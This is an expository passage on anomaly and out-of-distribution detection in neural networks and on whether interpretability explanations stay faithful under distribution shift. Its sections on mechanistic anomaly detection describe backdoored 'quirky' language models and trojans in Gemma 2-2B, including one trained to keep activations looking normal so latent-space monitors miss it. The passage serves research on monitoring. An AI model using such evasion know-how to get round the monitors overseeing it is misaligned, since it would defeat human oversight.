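To set up a Mahalanobis detector, which takes its name from a statistical measure of distance, a developer runs the training images through the network and records their activation vectors at one layer, usually the last one before the class scores. The developer then computes the mean vector μᵢ of each class i and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the vectors spread around their means in each direction. A new input x with activation vector e(x) gets an outlier score equal to its squared distance from the nearest class mean:

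score(x) = minimum over i of (e(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μᵢ)

Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which normal inputs vary little. Suppose a latent space has two uncorrelated dimensions, with variance 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. A point 2 units from the class mean along the first dimension scores 2²/4 = 1. A point 1 unit from the mean along the second scores 1²/0.25 = 4, so it counts as more unusual even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller.

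A nearest-neighbour detector keeps the training vectors and measures the distance from a new vector to the closest one. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its mean, but it has to store and search a large reference set.

### A sparse autoencoder for each layer

A third kind of detector compares learned features instead of raw activations. SAID, the method that Karmacharya and colleagues introduced in 2026, works in four steps:

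1. Choose several layers of a trained image classifier and train a separate sparse autoencoder on the activations of each, using only in-distribution images. The classifier itself does not change.
2. For every class and every chosen layer, average the sparse codes of the training images in that class and store the result.
3. For a new input x, take the class that the network predicts. At each layer l, compare the input's sparse code zₗ with the stored mean code mₗ for that class.
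4. Average the comparisons over the layers, and flag the input if the average is below a threshold τ.

The comparison in the third step is the cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

sₗ(x) = (zₗ · mₗ) / (‖zₗ‖ × ‖mₗ‖)

If the mean code for "dog" is (3, 4, 0), an input with the code (4, 3, 0) has a cosine similarity to it of 24/25 = 0.96, while one with the code (0, 3, 4) has a similarity of 12/25 = 0.48. Multiplying an input's code by ten doesn't change its similarity, so the score depends on which features are active and in what proportion. In tests of several distance measures, cosine similarity did best overall.

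Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. For the transformer, they used four layers and codes with 2,048 features, of which at most 128 were active in the two earlier layers and at most 384 in the two later ones. With 1,000 classes and four layers, the method stores 4,000 mean codes. The table gives the transformer's AUROC and FPR95, in per cent, under semantic shift.

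| Outliers | SAID | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 72.6 / 83.8 | 71.3 / 84.0 | 64.9 / 87.3 |
| NINCO (other unfamiliar objects) | 87.3 / 47.8 | 86.4 / 48.9 | 81.7 / 55.7 |
| Textures | 95.3 / 20.2 | 89.3 / 39.3 | 90.9 / 33.9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.6 / 3.5 | 93.8 / 13.6 | 94.7 / 11.0 |
| Average of eight sets | 92.4 / 26.4 | 89.4 / 35.2 | 87.4 / 37.1 |

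SAID had the best average of the eight methods compared, but most of its lead comes from easy cases. Its AUROC is 5 to 6 points higher than the Mahalanobis detector's on textures, digits, clothing and COVID-19 images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. On the other four sets, its lead averages 0.8 points. On SSB-Hard, SAID classifies more than four in five outliers as normal.

SAID's advantage also depends on the network. With the ResNet-50, its average AUROC was 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for the next-best method. On SSB-Hard, it reached 64.3%, while a detector that uses only the highest class score reached 72.5%.

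### What the layers and the labels add

Using earlier layers along with the last one improved SAID on every dataset. Unfamiliar objects stood out most in the last layer, while textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers. In the last layer, corrupted photographs largely overlapped with clean ones. Good training should produce this overlap, because a classifier that correctly labels blurred photographs of dogs has to represent them much like sharp ones by the time it computes the class scores.

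The nearest-neighbour detector gained even more from the earlier layers than SAID did, so part of the benefit comes from the choice of layers rather than the sparse features. A practitioner also can't know in advance which layer will matter. Karmacharya and colleagues found that an unweighted average over layers was robust, and that weighting the layers well requires some knowledge of which outliers to expect.

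The labels on the sparse features could help someone understand why an input was flagged. To check the labels, the team used 200 normal images, 200 with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift, and had a vision-language model judge whether the labels of the most active features fitted each image. The labels fitted normal images more often than either kind of outlier, and the gap was larger in later layers. The paper notes that a mismatch in a later layer can result from a difference that arose earlier, so the labels do not show where the difference began.

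The same model wrote and judged the labels, so a mistake common to both steps could inflate the agreement. The autoencoder also learned all its features from the training images, so the labels for an outlier list familiar things it resembles and leave out whatever is new about it. The test did not measure whether the labels help a person decide what to do with a flagged image.

### Why most flags are false alarms

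Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is an outlier and that the threshold flags 5% of normal inputs. With SAID's average FPR95 of 26.4%, the monitor catches 73.6% of the outliers. The share of flags that are real outliers is then

(0.001 × 0.736) / (0.001 × 0.736 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0145

or about 1.5%. An operator would have to deal with about 68 false alarms for each real outlier. If the outliers were as hard to detect as those in SSB-Hard, only about 0.3% of flags would be real.

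Unlike AUROC and FPR95, the area under the precision-recall curve depends on how rare outliers are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty, calls this metric particularly informative when outliers are rare. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers (the 1.5% above), and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. For precision to reach 50%, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.07% of normal inputs while still catching 73.6% of outliers. In practice, a threshold that strict would also miss more outliers.

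Flags are more useful when many outliers arrive together, for example after a change of supplier brings in new kinds of product. If half of the inputs in a batch are outliers, the same monitor flags 39% of the batch instead of about 5%, and 94% of the flagged inputs are outliers. A jump in the flag rate can therefore reveal a change, even though a single flag is weak evidence on its own.

### Outliers that land among normal inputs

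A more accurate threshold cannot help when an outlier produces the same activations as a normal input. Li and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and pictures of the two overlapped heavily in its latent space. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from normal inputs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Denain and Steinhardt's results for networks trained with a missing class suggest the same problem, since explanations of the unfamiliar class looked much like those of familiar ones.

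To estimate how much of this error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from both normal images and the outliers it would have to recognise, an advantage no real detector has. For outliers similar to ImageNet's classes, the classifier still had more than 5% error (100% minus the AUROC), even with features from a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method that uses these features, but strictly it is a limit for linear classifiers on one layer. SAID's results show that earlier layers can contain more information, though those layers gave SAID little advantage over the Mahalanobis detector on SSB-Hard.

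Real detectors fall well short of this limit because the directions that matter in latent space are unknown. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a particular set of outliers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

A one-dimensional example shows why no distance measure can solve this. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Distance from 0 makes −3 and 3 equally suspicious. But at −3 the normal curve is about 3,000 times as high as the outlier curve, while at 3 the outlier curve is about 55 times as high as the normal one. The best score is the input's value itself, but choosing it requires knowing that the outliers lie to the right.

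### Explaining a flag

An operator who receives a flag will want to know what is unusual about the input. A simple way to address this is to show the training images closest to it in latent space. Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, warn that these neighbours take no part in the prediction. Even when they have the same predicted label as the new image, it is unclear how similar the network's reasons for that label are.

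Their solution is to train a second network, which learns to imitate the first but computes each class score from the input's similarity to a set of real training images, called prototypes:

class score = b + sum over k of wₖ × ReLU(similarity of x to prototype k)

Training sets the weights wₖ and the constant b. The prototypes now determine the output, and each one's contribution is easy to see. A heat map also shows which pixels make the input similar to each prototype. Low similarity to every prototype marks the input as an outlier. Chong and colleagues report promising outlier detection without a loss of accuracy. But the explanation describes the second network, so a practitioner has to deploy that network instead of the original. The closest prototypes also show only which familiar images an outlier most resembles.

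Another option is to mark the part of the picture that the network finds unfamiliar. For this purpose, Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, start from a competency score, an estimated lower bound on the chance that the predicted label is right:

competency score = P(label is right, given that x is in-distribution) × P(x is in-distribution)

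The second factor comes from Mahalanobis distances. If the factors are 0.95 and 0.4, the score is their product, 0.38. The true chance of a correct label may be higher, because the network could also label an outlier correctly.

Pohland and Tomlin tried five ways to find the image regions responsible for a low score. Three recompute the score after changing the image. One crops it, another hides everything except one segment, and the third alters one segment at a time. A fourth method uses the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The fifth hides a segment and has an autoencoder fill it in from the network's features, on the assumption that a poor reconstruction indicates unfamiliar content.

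They compared the resulting maps with hand-drawn labels of the regions that contained something absent from the training data. The methods based on gradients and reconstruction were the most promising, with high accuracy and short computation times. These maps show which regions make the label uncertain, whereas an ordinary attribution map shows which regions led to the label. They work best when the uncertainty comes from a distinct unfamiliar object. They are produced only when a detector flags the input, so an outlier like the dog among the cats may get a high score and no map. Explanations can also be used for detection, with the size of an explanation serving as an outlier score.

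### Unusual routes through the network

An ordinary-looking input can still cause a network to behave abnormally. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model reaches by an unusual internal route, even if nobody can describe that route. The idea comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".)

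In the proposal's example, a model predicts what the security cameras guarding a diamond in a vault will show. In all the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The output is the same in both cases, so the monitor has to check whether the usual explanation for it still applies. ARC stresses that this differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model can process an outlier in the normal way, or process an innocuous input abnormally.

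ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. Researchers have therefore tested simpler methods on planted faults. These tests supply the input that triggers the fault, so the detector only has to recognise it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies language models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. An anomaly detector collects the outputs of probes at every layer and measures their Mahalanobis distance from the outputs on normal examples. Those examples include only Alice's easy questions, but the detector has to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The setup reflects the fact that people can often check a model's answers only on easy cases.

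In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that such detectors were partly recognising the name Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted data. Detection became harder on most tasks. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC averaged 82% on Mistral 7B and 74% on Llama 3.1 8B. Sparse autoencoder features did no better on Llama, at 73% to 74%.

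The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, they averaged 86% to 97%. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, they averaged 49% for Mistral and 53% for Llama, although both models had learned the planted behaviour. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. The detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed together, so running several would not have solved the problem. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector that counts sparse features never active on trusted data.

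*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a possible reason. Current sparse methods identify which features are active, but not the mechanism, which is the computation the network's parameters perform on those features. Different computations can involve the same active features.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method draws many slightly altered copies of the network, with parameters close to the trained ones, and records each copy's loss on the new input and on a set of trusted inputs. Since the new input has no known label, the loss measures departure from the original network's own prediction. The score is the average correlation:

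score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr[loss on z, loss on x]

The correlation measures how the losses on two inputs vary together across the altered copies of the network. If both inputs depend on the same parameters, a change that increases the loss on one tends to increase it on the other. A trojan that leaves ordinary behaviour intact has to rely mostly on parameters that matter little for ordinary inputs, so the loss on a triggered input varies separately from the loss on ordinary inputs, and the correlation is low.

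The table compares the AUROCs, in per cent, of this method and four latent-space detectors on trojans in a small language model, Gemma 2-2B.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of the four latent-space detectors | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 94.3 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 55.4 | 76.1 | 98.2 |
| A trojan trained to keep activations looking normal | 66.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

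The last two rows show that latent-space detectors can miss a planted fault that works nearly every time, especially if an attacker designs it to evade them. On image classifiers, the new method beat earlier defences, scoring 0.93 against 0.83 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5. Those scores are for trojans planted by altering 5% of the training images. When attackers altered only 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither defence helped much. All these figures use the best threshold for each test, which a user would not know.

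The evidence on outliers is preliminary. When Keenan and colleagues ran photographs of house numbers through a network trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed separate clusters, and the method was competitive on a standard detection benchmark. It needs far more computation than a latent-space detector, so they suggest using it to confirm flags from a less compute-intensive monitor. It also needs trusted inputs that the model both answers correctly and processes internally in the right way.

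A monitor that looks for unusual routes through the network can only flag inputs that the network processes differently from trusted ones. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, a classifier learned to recognise birds by the sky behind them. Every trusted picture of a bird would involve the sky cue, so the network would classify a dog in front of a sky as a bird by its usual route, and the monitor would have nothing unusual to detect. A model may also need an unfamiliar route to handle a new situation well, and the monitor would flag that too.

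### Unusual, wrong and harmful

A flag from any of these monitors can suggest that the input is unusual, that the model is wrong, or that the outcome will be harmful. The evidence so far mostly concerns whether the input is unusual. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how well an input being unusual predicts that the model is wrong.

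One example brightens the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. A network labels 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% after moderate brightening and 55.2% after stronger brightening. It isn't obvious how much brightening makes a picture an outlier. Suppose a monitor flags every strongly brightened picture and no others. The network would have labelled 552 of every 1,000 flagged pictures correctly, and it would mislabel 63 of every 1,000 originals that pass.

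Guérin and colleagues repeated this thought experiment with 27 sets of outliers and two kinds of network, giving each network an imaginary detector that flags every outlier and nothing else. With images from unfamiliar classes, which a classifier can never label correctly, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also makes mistakes on normal images. With covariate shift and deliberately misleading images, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct predictions.

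The 7% figure depends on test sets full of outliers. If only 1 input in 1,000 comes from an unfamiliar class and the network is right on 93.7% of the rest, it makes about 6,400 errors on 100,000 inputs, and outliers cause 100 of them. A perfect outlier detector would catch less than 2% of the errors. It would not make the network much more accurate, but it could still be worth having if those 100 errors are the dangerous ones.

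Standard benchmarks can penalise a monitor for flagging the model's errors. They count every test image from the known classes as normal, so flagging a misclassified one counts as a false alarm. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared plain softmax confidence with another method, GradNorm. The FPR95 of softmax confidence was about 28 points worse than GradNorm's when all test images from the known classes counted as normal, but about 17 points better when only correctly classified ones did. The choice of detector can therefore depend on whether the goal is to find outliers or errors.

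Unusual internal processing does not reliably indicate an error either. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, Bob's faulty rule often gave the same correct answer as Alice's. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector detected Bob's prompts slightly better when the two answers matched (AUROC 83%) than when they differed (79%).

Training a network to be less confident on outliers can make it less accurate under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to spread its confidence evenly over the classes on a set of outliers. The trained network was better at detecting most unfamiliar classes, but its accuracy under covariate shift was more than 10% lower. A hospital that wants its network to keep working after a change of scanner might prefer the ordinary one.

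Whether an error is harmful depends on how the system uses the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) study a network that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image. An error of more than two pixels would hardly matter in most uses of image recognition, but here it can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

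Their monitor checks for the features the network needs. They split the network's activations into 512 sparse features and sort these by how evenly they occur across images from two simulators and two satellite sources. Features that are equally common in all four, such as runway edges, count as content, and the rest count as style. The monitor treats a prediction as unreliable by default, and each relevant feature it finds can only raise confidence in the prediction. With 34 features, 78% of them content, it reached an AUROC of 96%.

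That test used artificial outliers, made by cropping the same images so that all four runway corners were outside the frame. Unlike SAID, the monitor learned from examples of these outliers, so the result shows that it can tell whether a runway is in view, but not that it can recognise a bad estimate when a runway is in view. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4, partly because it did badly on heavily obscured runways. Those images belonged to the class that Valentin and colleagues trained the monitor to accept.

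## Whether explanations stay faithful when inputs change

Analysts usually build an explanation from ordinary data and check it on more data of the same kind. The explanation is in effect a small model fitted to a large one, so it can match the network on familiar inputs and differ from it on others, just as two networks with the same test score can. Researchers test for this by comparing the explanation with the network on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

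### Simplified copies of a bracket matcher

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict each next symbol in sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten levels deep. Choosing the right closing bracket is hardest when its opening bracket is far back in the sequence, so the team scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

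The networks seemed to solve this in two steps. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position. The second layer uses attention, which lets a transformer bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Each position has a query vector and a key vector, and the network compares the current query with every earlier key to produce weights that add up to 1. Here, most of the weight went to the latest unclosed bracket, which the network found by matching depths.

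Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the keys and queries in 1,000 training sequences. The simplified network keeps the first few directions and discards the rest.
- Clustering replaces each key or query with the nearest of a small number of typical vectors.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score instead of spreading it.

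Analysts often use the first two to visualize a network's internal vectors. Friedman and colleagues ran each simplified version as a working network to compare its predictions with those of the original.

The original networks were perfect on bracket structures from the training data, nearly perfect on new structures, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more than ten levels deep. The SVD version with only four of the 32 dimensions made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar structures, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones. Someone who trusted the four-dimensional version would have expected the network to fail on inputs it handled well.

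The four-dimensional version understated the network's ability because the strongest directions encode coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. This information helps match brackets because the number of symbols between a bracket and its partner is always even, and it may be enough on easy sequences. Harder sequences require the exact depth, which the network represents less strongly. The simplified versions' mistakes fit this explanation, since their attention usually went to a bracket an even number of positions from the right one. A direction can therefore account for very little of the variation in the training data and still determine the output on a new input.

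An eight-dimensional version of the network did badly at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The sequences used for the SVD were not nested that deeply, so the SVD would probably have discarded any direction that the network needs only at those depths. Friedman and colleagues infer this from plots of the vectors and do not claim to have proved it.

One-hot attention had the opposite effect: it matched the original on new structures and was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. On deep sequences, the original sometimes gives the most weight to the right bracket while also giving a lot to others. Suppose the right bracket is round and has a weight of 0.4, while two square brackets have 0.3 each. The square brackets together outweigh the round one, so the network may predict a square closing bracket. One-hot attention ignores the square brackets and gets the answer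 right. Because the simplification removes the weakness that causes the failure, an analyst who relied on it would expect the network to be more reliable than it is.

The team repeated the SVD test on somewhat larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. These networks were trained on Java functions with brackets nested up to three levels deep. The team simplified one attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer) at a time. The simplified networks' predictions matched the originals' more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. There was no such gap between Java code with shallower and deeper nesting, perhaps because other cues in real code indicate which bracket comes next.

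The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head seems to copy earlier words, which requires precise information about where they occurred. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which the network can predict from nearby text. An average over all characters would therefore hide the places where the explanation is least reliable. All these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors.

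### When learned features no longer fit

Fitting the simplification to unfamiliar data as well might reduce such gaps. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for sparse autoencoders in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from a dictionary of feature directions, which it learns from ordinary inputs. Under a distribution shift, the network may use different directions in latent space, and the dictionary may no longer cover them.

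To measure this, Lim and colleagues start from the second-moment matrix M, which is the average of hhᵀ over activation vectors h. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the activations are largest on average. The first r of them span the active subspace. Let Π_new be the matrix that projects a vector onto the active subspace for the new inputs, and Π_dict the matrix that projects it onto the r main directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is

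Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero if the two subspaces coincide.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first assumes that the dictionary matches the active subspace for familiar inputs:

Δ ≤ (2/γ_old) × ‖M_new − M_old‖

Here γ_old is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues of M_old. When γ_old is large, meaning the familiar active directions are well separated from the rest, a small change in the second moments can produce only a small gap.

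The second bound concerns reconstruction. Let E be the average squared length of the part of h that the dictionary's subspace misses, minus the lowest value that any subspace with r dimensions could achieve. Then

(γ_new/2) × Δ² ≤ E ≤ ((λ_max − λ_min)/2) × Δ²

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new, and γ_new, which must be positive, is the same difference as before for the new inputs. Any misalignment therefore has a cost, and the cost grows at most with the square of the gap.

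As a two-dimensional example, suppose familiar activations have an average squared size of 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, and the dictionary keeps only the horizontal direction. New inputs rotate this pattern by 30 degrees. The gap is then √2 × sin 30° ≈ 0.71, so the first bound, which allows up to 1.41, is loose. The dictionary now captures 4 × cos² 30° + 1 × sin² 30° = 3.25 out of a total of 5 and misses 1.75. The best single direction would miss only 1, so E is 0.75. The second bound is exact here, since both sides equal (3/2) × 0.5 = 0.75.

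### Correcting the dictionary

The correction first rotates the dictionary onto the active subspace estimated from the new inputs, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. It then adjusts the individual feature directions to rebuild the new activations better, with penalties for leaving the new subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same features with the same strength. Both steps have exact formulas and need no training. The correction took 0.5 seconds on GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds on Pythia-1.4B, two older language models, while learning a new dictionary took about 39 minutes and 4 hours, respectively.

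Lim and colleagues tested it mainly on transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that rebuild a component's output from its input. They used two measures, which the table gives before and after the correction. The feature-removal score is the normalised drop in the model's output score after removing the 32 most important features. Higher is better, and the score can exceed 1. The reconstruction cost is the size of the change in the model's loss when rebuilt activations replace the real ones, so lower is better.

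| Model and new text | Feature-removal score | Reconstruction cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, later web text | 1.017 → 1.494 | 0.0281 → 0.0167 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 1.025 → 1.618 | 0.0201 → 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that invite false answers | 0.737 → 0.963 | 0.0473 → 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B, later web text | 1.091 → 1.354 | 0.0278 → 0.0269 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 → 1.652 | 0.0300 → 0.0230 |
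| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that invite false answers | 1.021 → 1.693 | 0.0354 → 0.0276 |

The gains were much smaller on the largest model tested, Llama-3.1-8B with a public sparse autoencoder. The feature-removal score rose from 0.789 to 0.794, and the reconstruction loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

The faithfulness gap was also an imperfect guide to faithfulness. On GPT-2 Small with the prompts that invite false answers, the first step alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the feature-removal score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Both steps together left a gap of 1.59 and raised the score to 0.96. The bounds concern how well a subspace captures the activations, and large activations do not necessarily have a large effect on the output. Lim and colleagues caution that a feature's meaning may change even if its activations stay the same. An analyst would have to recheck the old labels after the correction.

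The correction's main limitation for outliers is that it needs a sample of the new inputs. The experiments used about 2,048 activation vectors from the new kind of text. A hospital that has replaced its scanner could collect such a sample over the following days without labelling anything, but a practitioner facing the first outlier of its kind has none. One activation vector defines a single line in latent space and doesn't show which other directions the network would use on similar inputs. A language model produces a vector for each word or part of a word, so one long document could supply 2,048 of them, but they would describe that document and not necessarily the next one. Practitioners can therefore use the correction to repair explanations once a shift is under way, but not to predict how the network will respond to a future shift.

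### Scores that rise on unfamiliar text

A practitioner might hope that a standard faithfulness score would reveal when an explanation has stopped working. For text classifiers, two common scores use the words that an attribution method ranks as most important. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when those words are removed, and sufficiency measures how much confidence remains when only those words are left. Let p(x) be the model's confidence in its predicted label for the full text, and p(blank) its confidence in that label for an empty input. When confidence falls at each step, the normalised scores are

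comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x without the words)) / (p(x) − p(blank))

sufficiency = (p(the words alone) − p(blank)) / (p(x) − p(blank))

If confidence is 0.9 for the full text, 0.6 without the important words and 0.5 for a blank, comprehensiveness is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT classifiers on six collections of reviews and tested each on its own collection and two others. In many cases the two faithfulness scores rose on unfamiliar reviews, although the researchers had expected both to fall. The table shows comprehensiveness for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. SST contains single sentences labelled by sentiment, and IMDB contains film reviews. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

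| Test reviews | Accuracy (F1) | Random words | DeepLift | Integrated Gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

DeepLift, an attribution method that compares activations with those for a baseline, outscores randomly chosen words by 0.04 in all three rows. Its score is higher on the unfamiliar reviews, but the score for random words rises just as much, so the increase isn't evidence of better explanations. In another test, with a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27, DeepLift 0.25 and plain attention 0.22.

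One possible reason for the rise is that the denominator, the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on a blank, may be smaller for unfamiliar text. Suppose removing some random words lowers confidence by 0.1. If confidence is 0.9 for the full text and 0.5 for a blank, the score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the model is less sure about an unfamiliar text and starts at 0.7, the same drop gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, even though the words are still chosen at random.

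Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it scores higher there than randomly chosen words. Scaled attention passed this test in every case, so not all attributions are useless on unfamiliar text. Raw scores do not always rise on unfamiliar text. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used the same six dataset pairings and found higher scores on familiar text in every case except Yelp. A change in the raw score is therefore not good evidence that an explanation has become more or less faithful.

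### Circuits that fit one version of a task

For language models, many explanations take the form of a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly performs a given task. To check a circuit, analysts replace the signals on all the other connections and see whether the network still gives the right answers. A common score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

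where m is the margin by which the correct answer beats a wrong one, and "nothing" means that the analyst has replaced every signal. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full network.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. It compared 136 pairs of versions that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did.

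One of the tasks lists objects and the boxes that contain them, then asks what is in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The explanation no longer described the model on questions about the eighth object, even though few people would call such questions outliers.

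A high score doesn't even show that the circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions and looked for one circuit in Llama. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one found on the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit apparently combined parts of two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the examples by their attribution patterns before looking for circuits. This can reveal different mechanisms within a dataset, but not mechanisms the network uses only on inputs missing from the dataset.

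*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for finding more stable circuits in image classifiers by leaving out components whose role depends on the choice of examples. When the researchers repeated the search on shifted images of the same classes, the new circuits overlapped with the originals more than ordinary circuits did with theirs. But on ImageNet-O, a set of semantic outliers, the overlap varied widely with both methods. The method therefore seems to help more with changes in how familiar classes look than with unfamiliar classes.

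### When the test disturbs the circuit

A circuit's faithfulness score can also mislead on ordinary prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the one with the higher score also better reproduced the full model's behaviour on new prompts.

One study used four automated methods to find circuits for four language tasks. Its main faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts. The study measures behaviour by the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that agree with the full model's, except in one task, where any correct answer counts. Both tests replace the signals outside the circuit with signals recorded on another prompt. Depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the behaviour less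 well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits.

Some disagreement is expected because the two measures differ. A circuit that lowers the probability of an answer from 0.51 to 0.49 may change the answer while hardly affecting the faithfulness score. The losses were modest, averaging between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points among the misranked pairs. When the team computed faithfulness by replacing the outside signals with zeros, which is also common practice, the share of misranked pairs rose to between 37.6% and 44.1%.

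Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network. When an analyst replaces those signals, the components receive combinations of inputs that may never occur in normal use. In effect, the test gives them outliers, much as LIME and SHAP give a whole network altered inputs. The circuit that is less disrupted by the replacements may then score higher.

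To test this explanation, the team took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction also held on new prompts. The search tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result shows only that a suitable one usually exists. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. But restored signals may give a circuit information that it could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a better score. They also point out that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without containing the mechanism the model uses.

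### Treating an explanation as a prediction

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *Position*, a paper that calls for a science of how training shapes models. An explanation that identifies a real mechanism should predict what the model does under a controlled shift that leaves the mechanism intact but breaks the competing shortcuts. Suppose an analyst believed that Adebayo and colleagues' classifier, which learned from birds in front of skies, recognised birds by their shape. Placing birds in front of a bamboo forest would preserve their shape but remove the sky, which the classifier might be using as a shortcut. If the classifier no longer recognised the birds, the explanation would be wrong. To design such a test, the analyst has to ask which other explanations would fit the evidence so far, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026)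 recommends.

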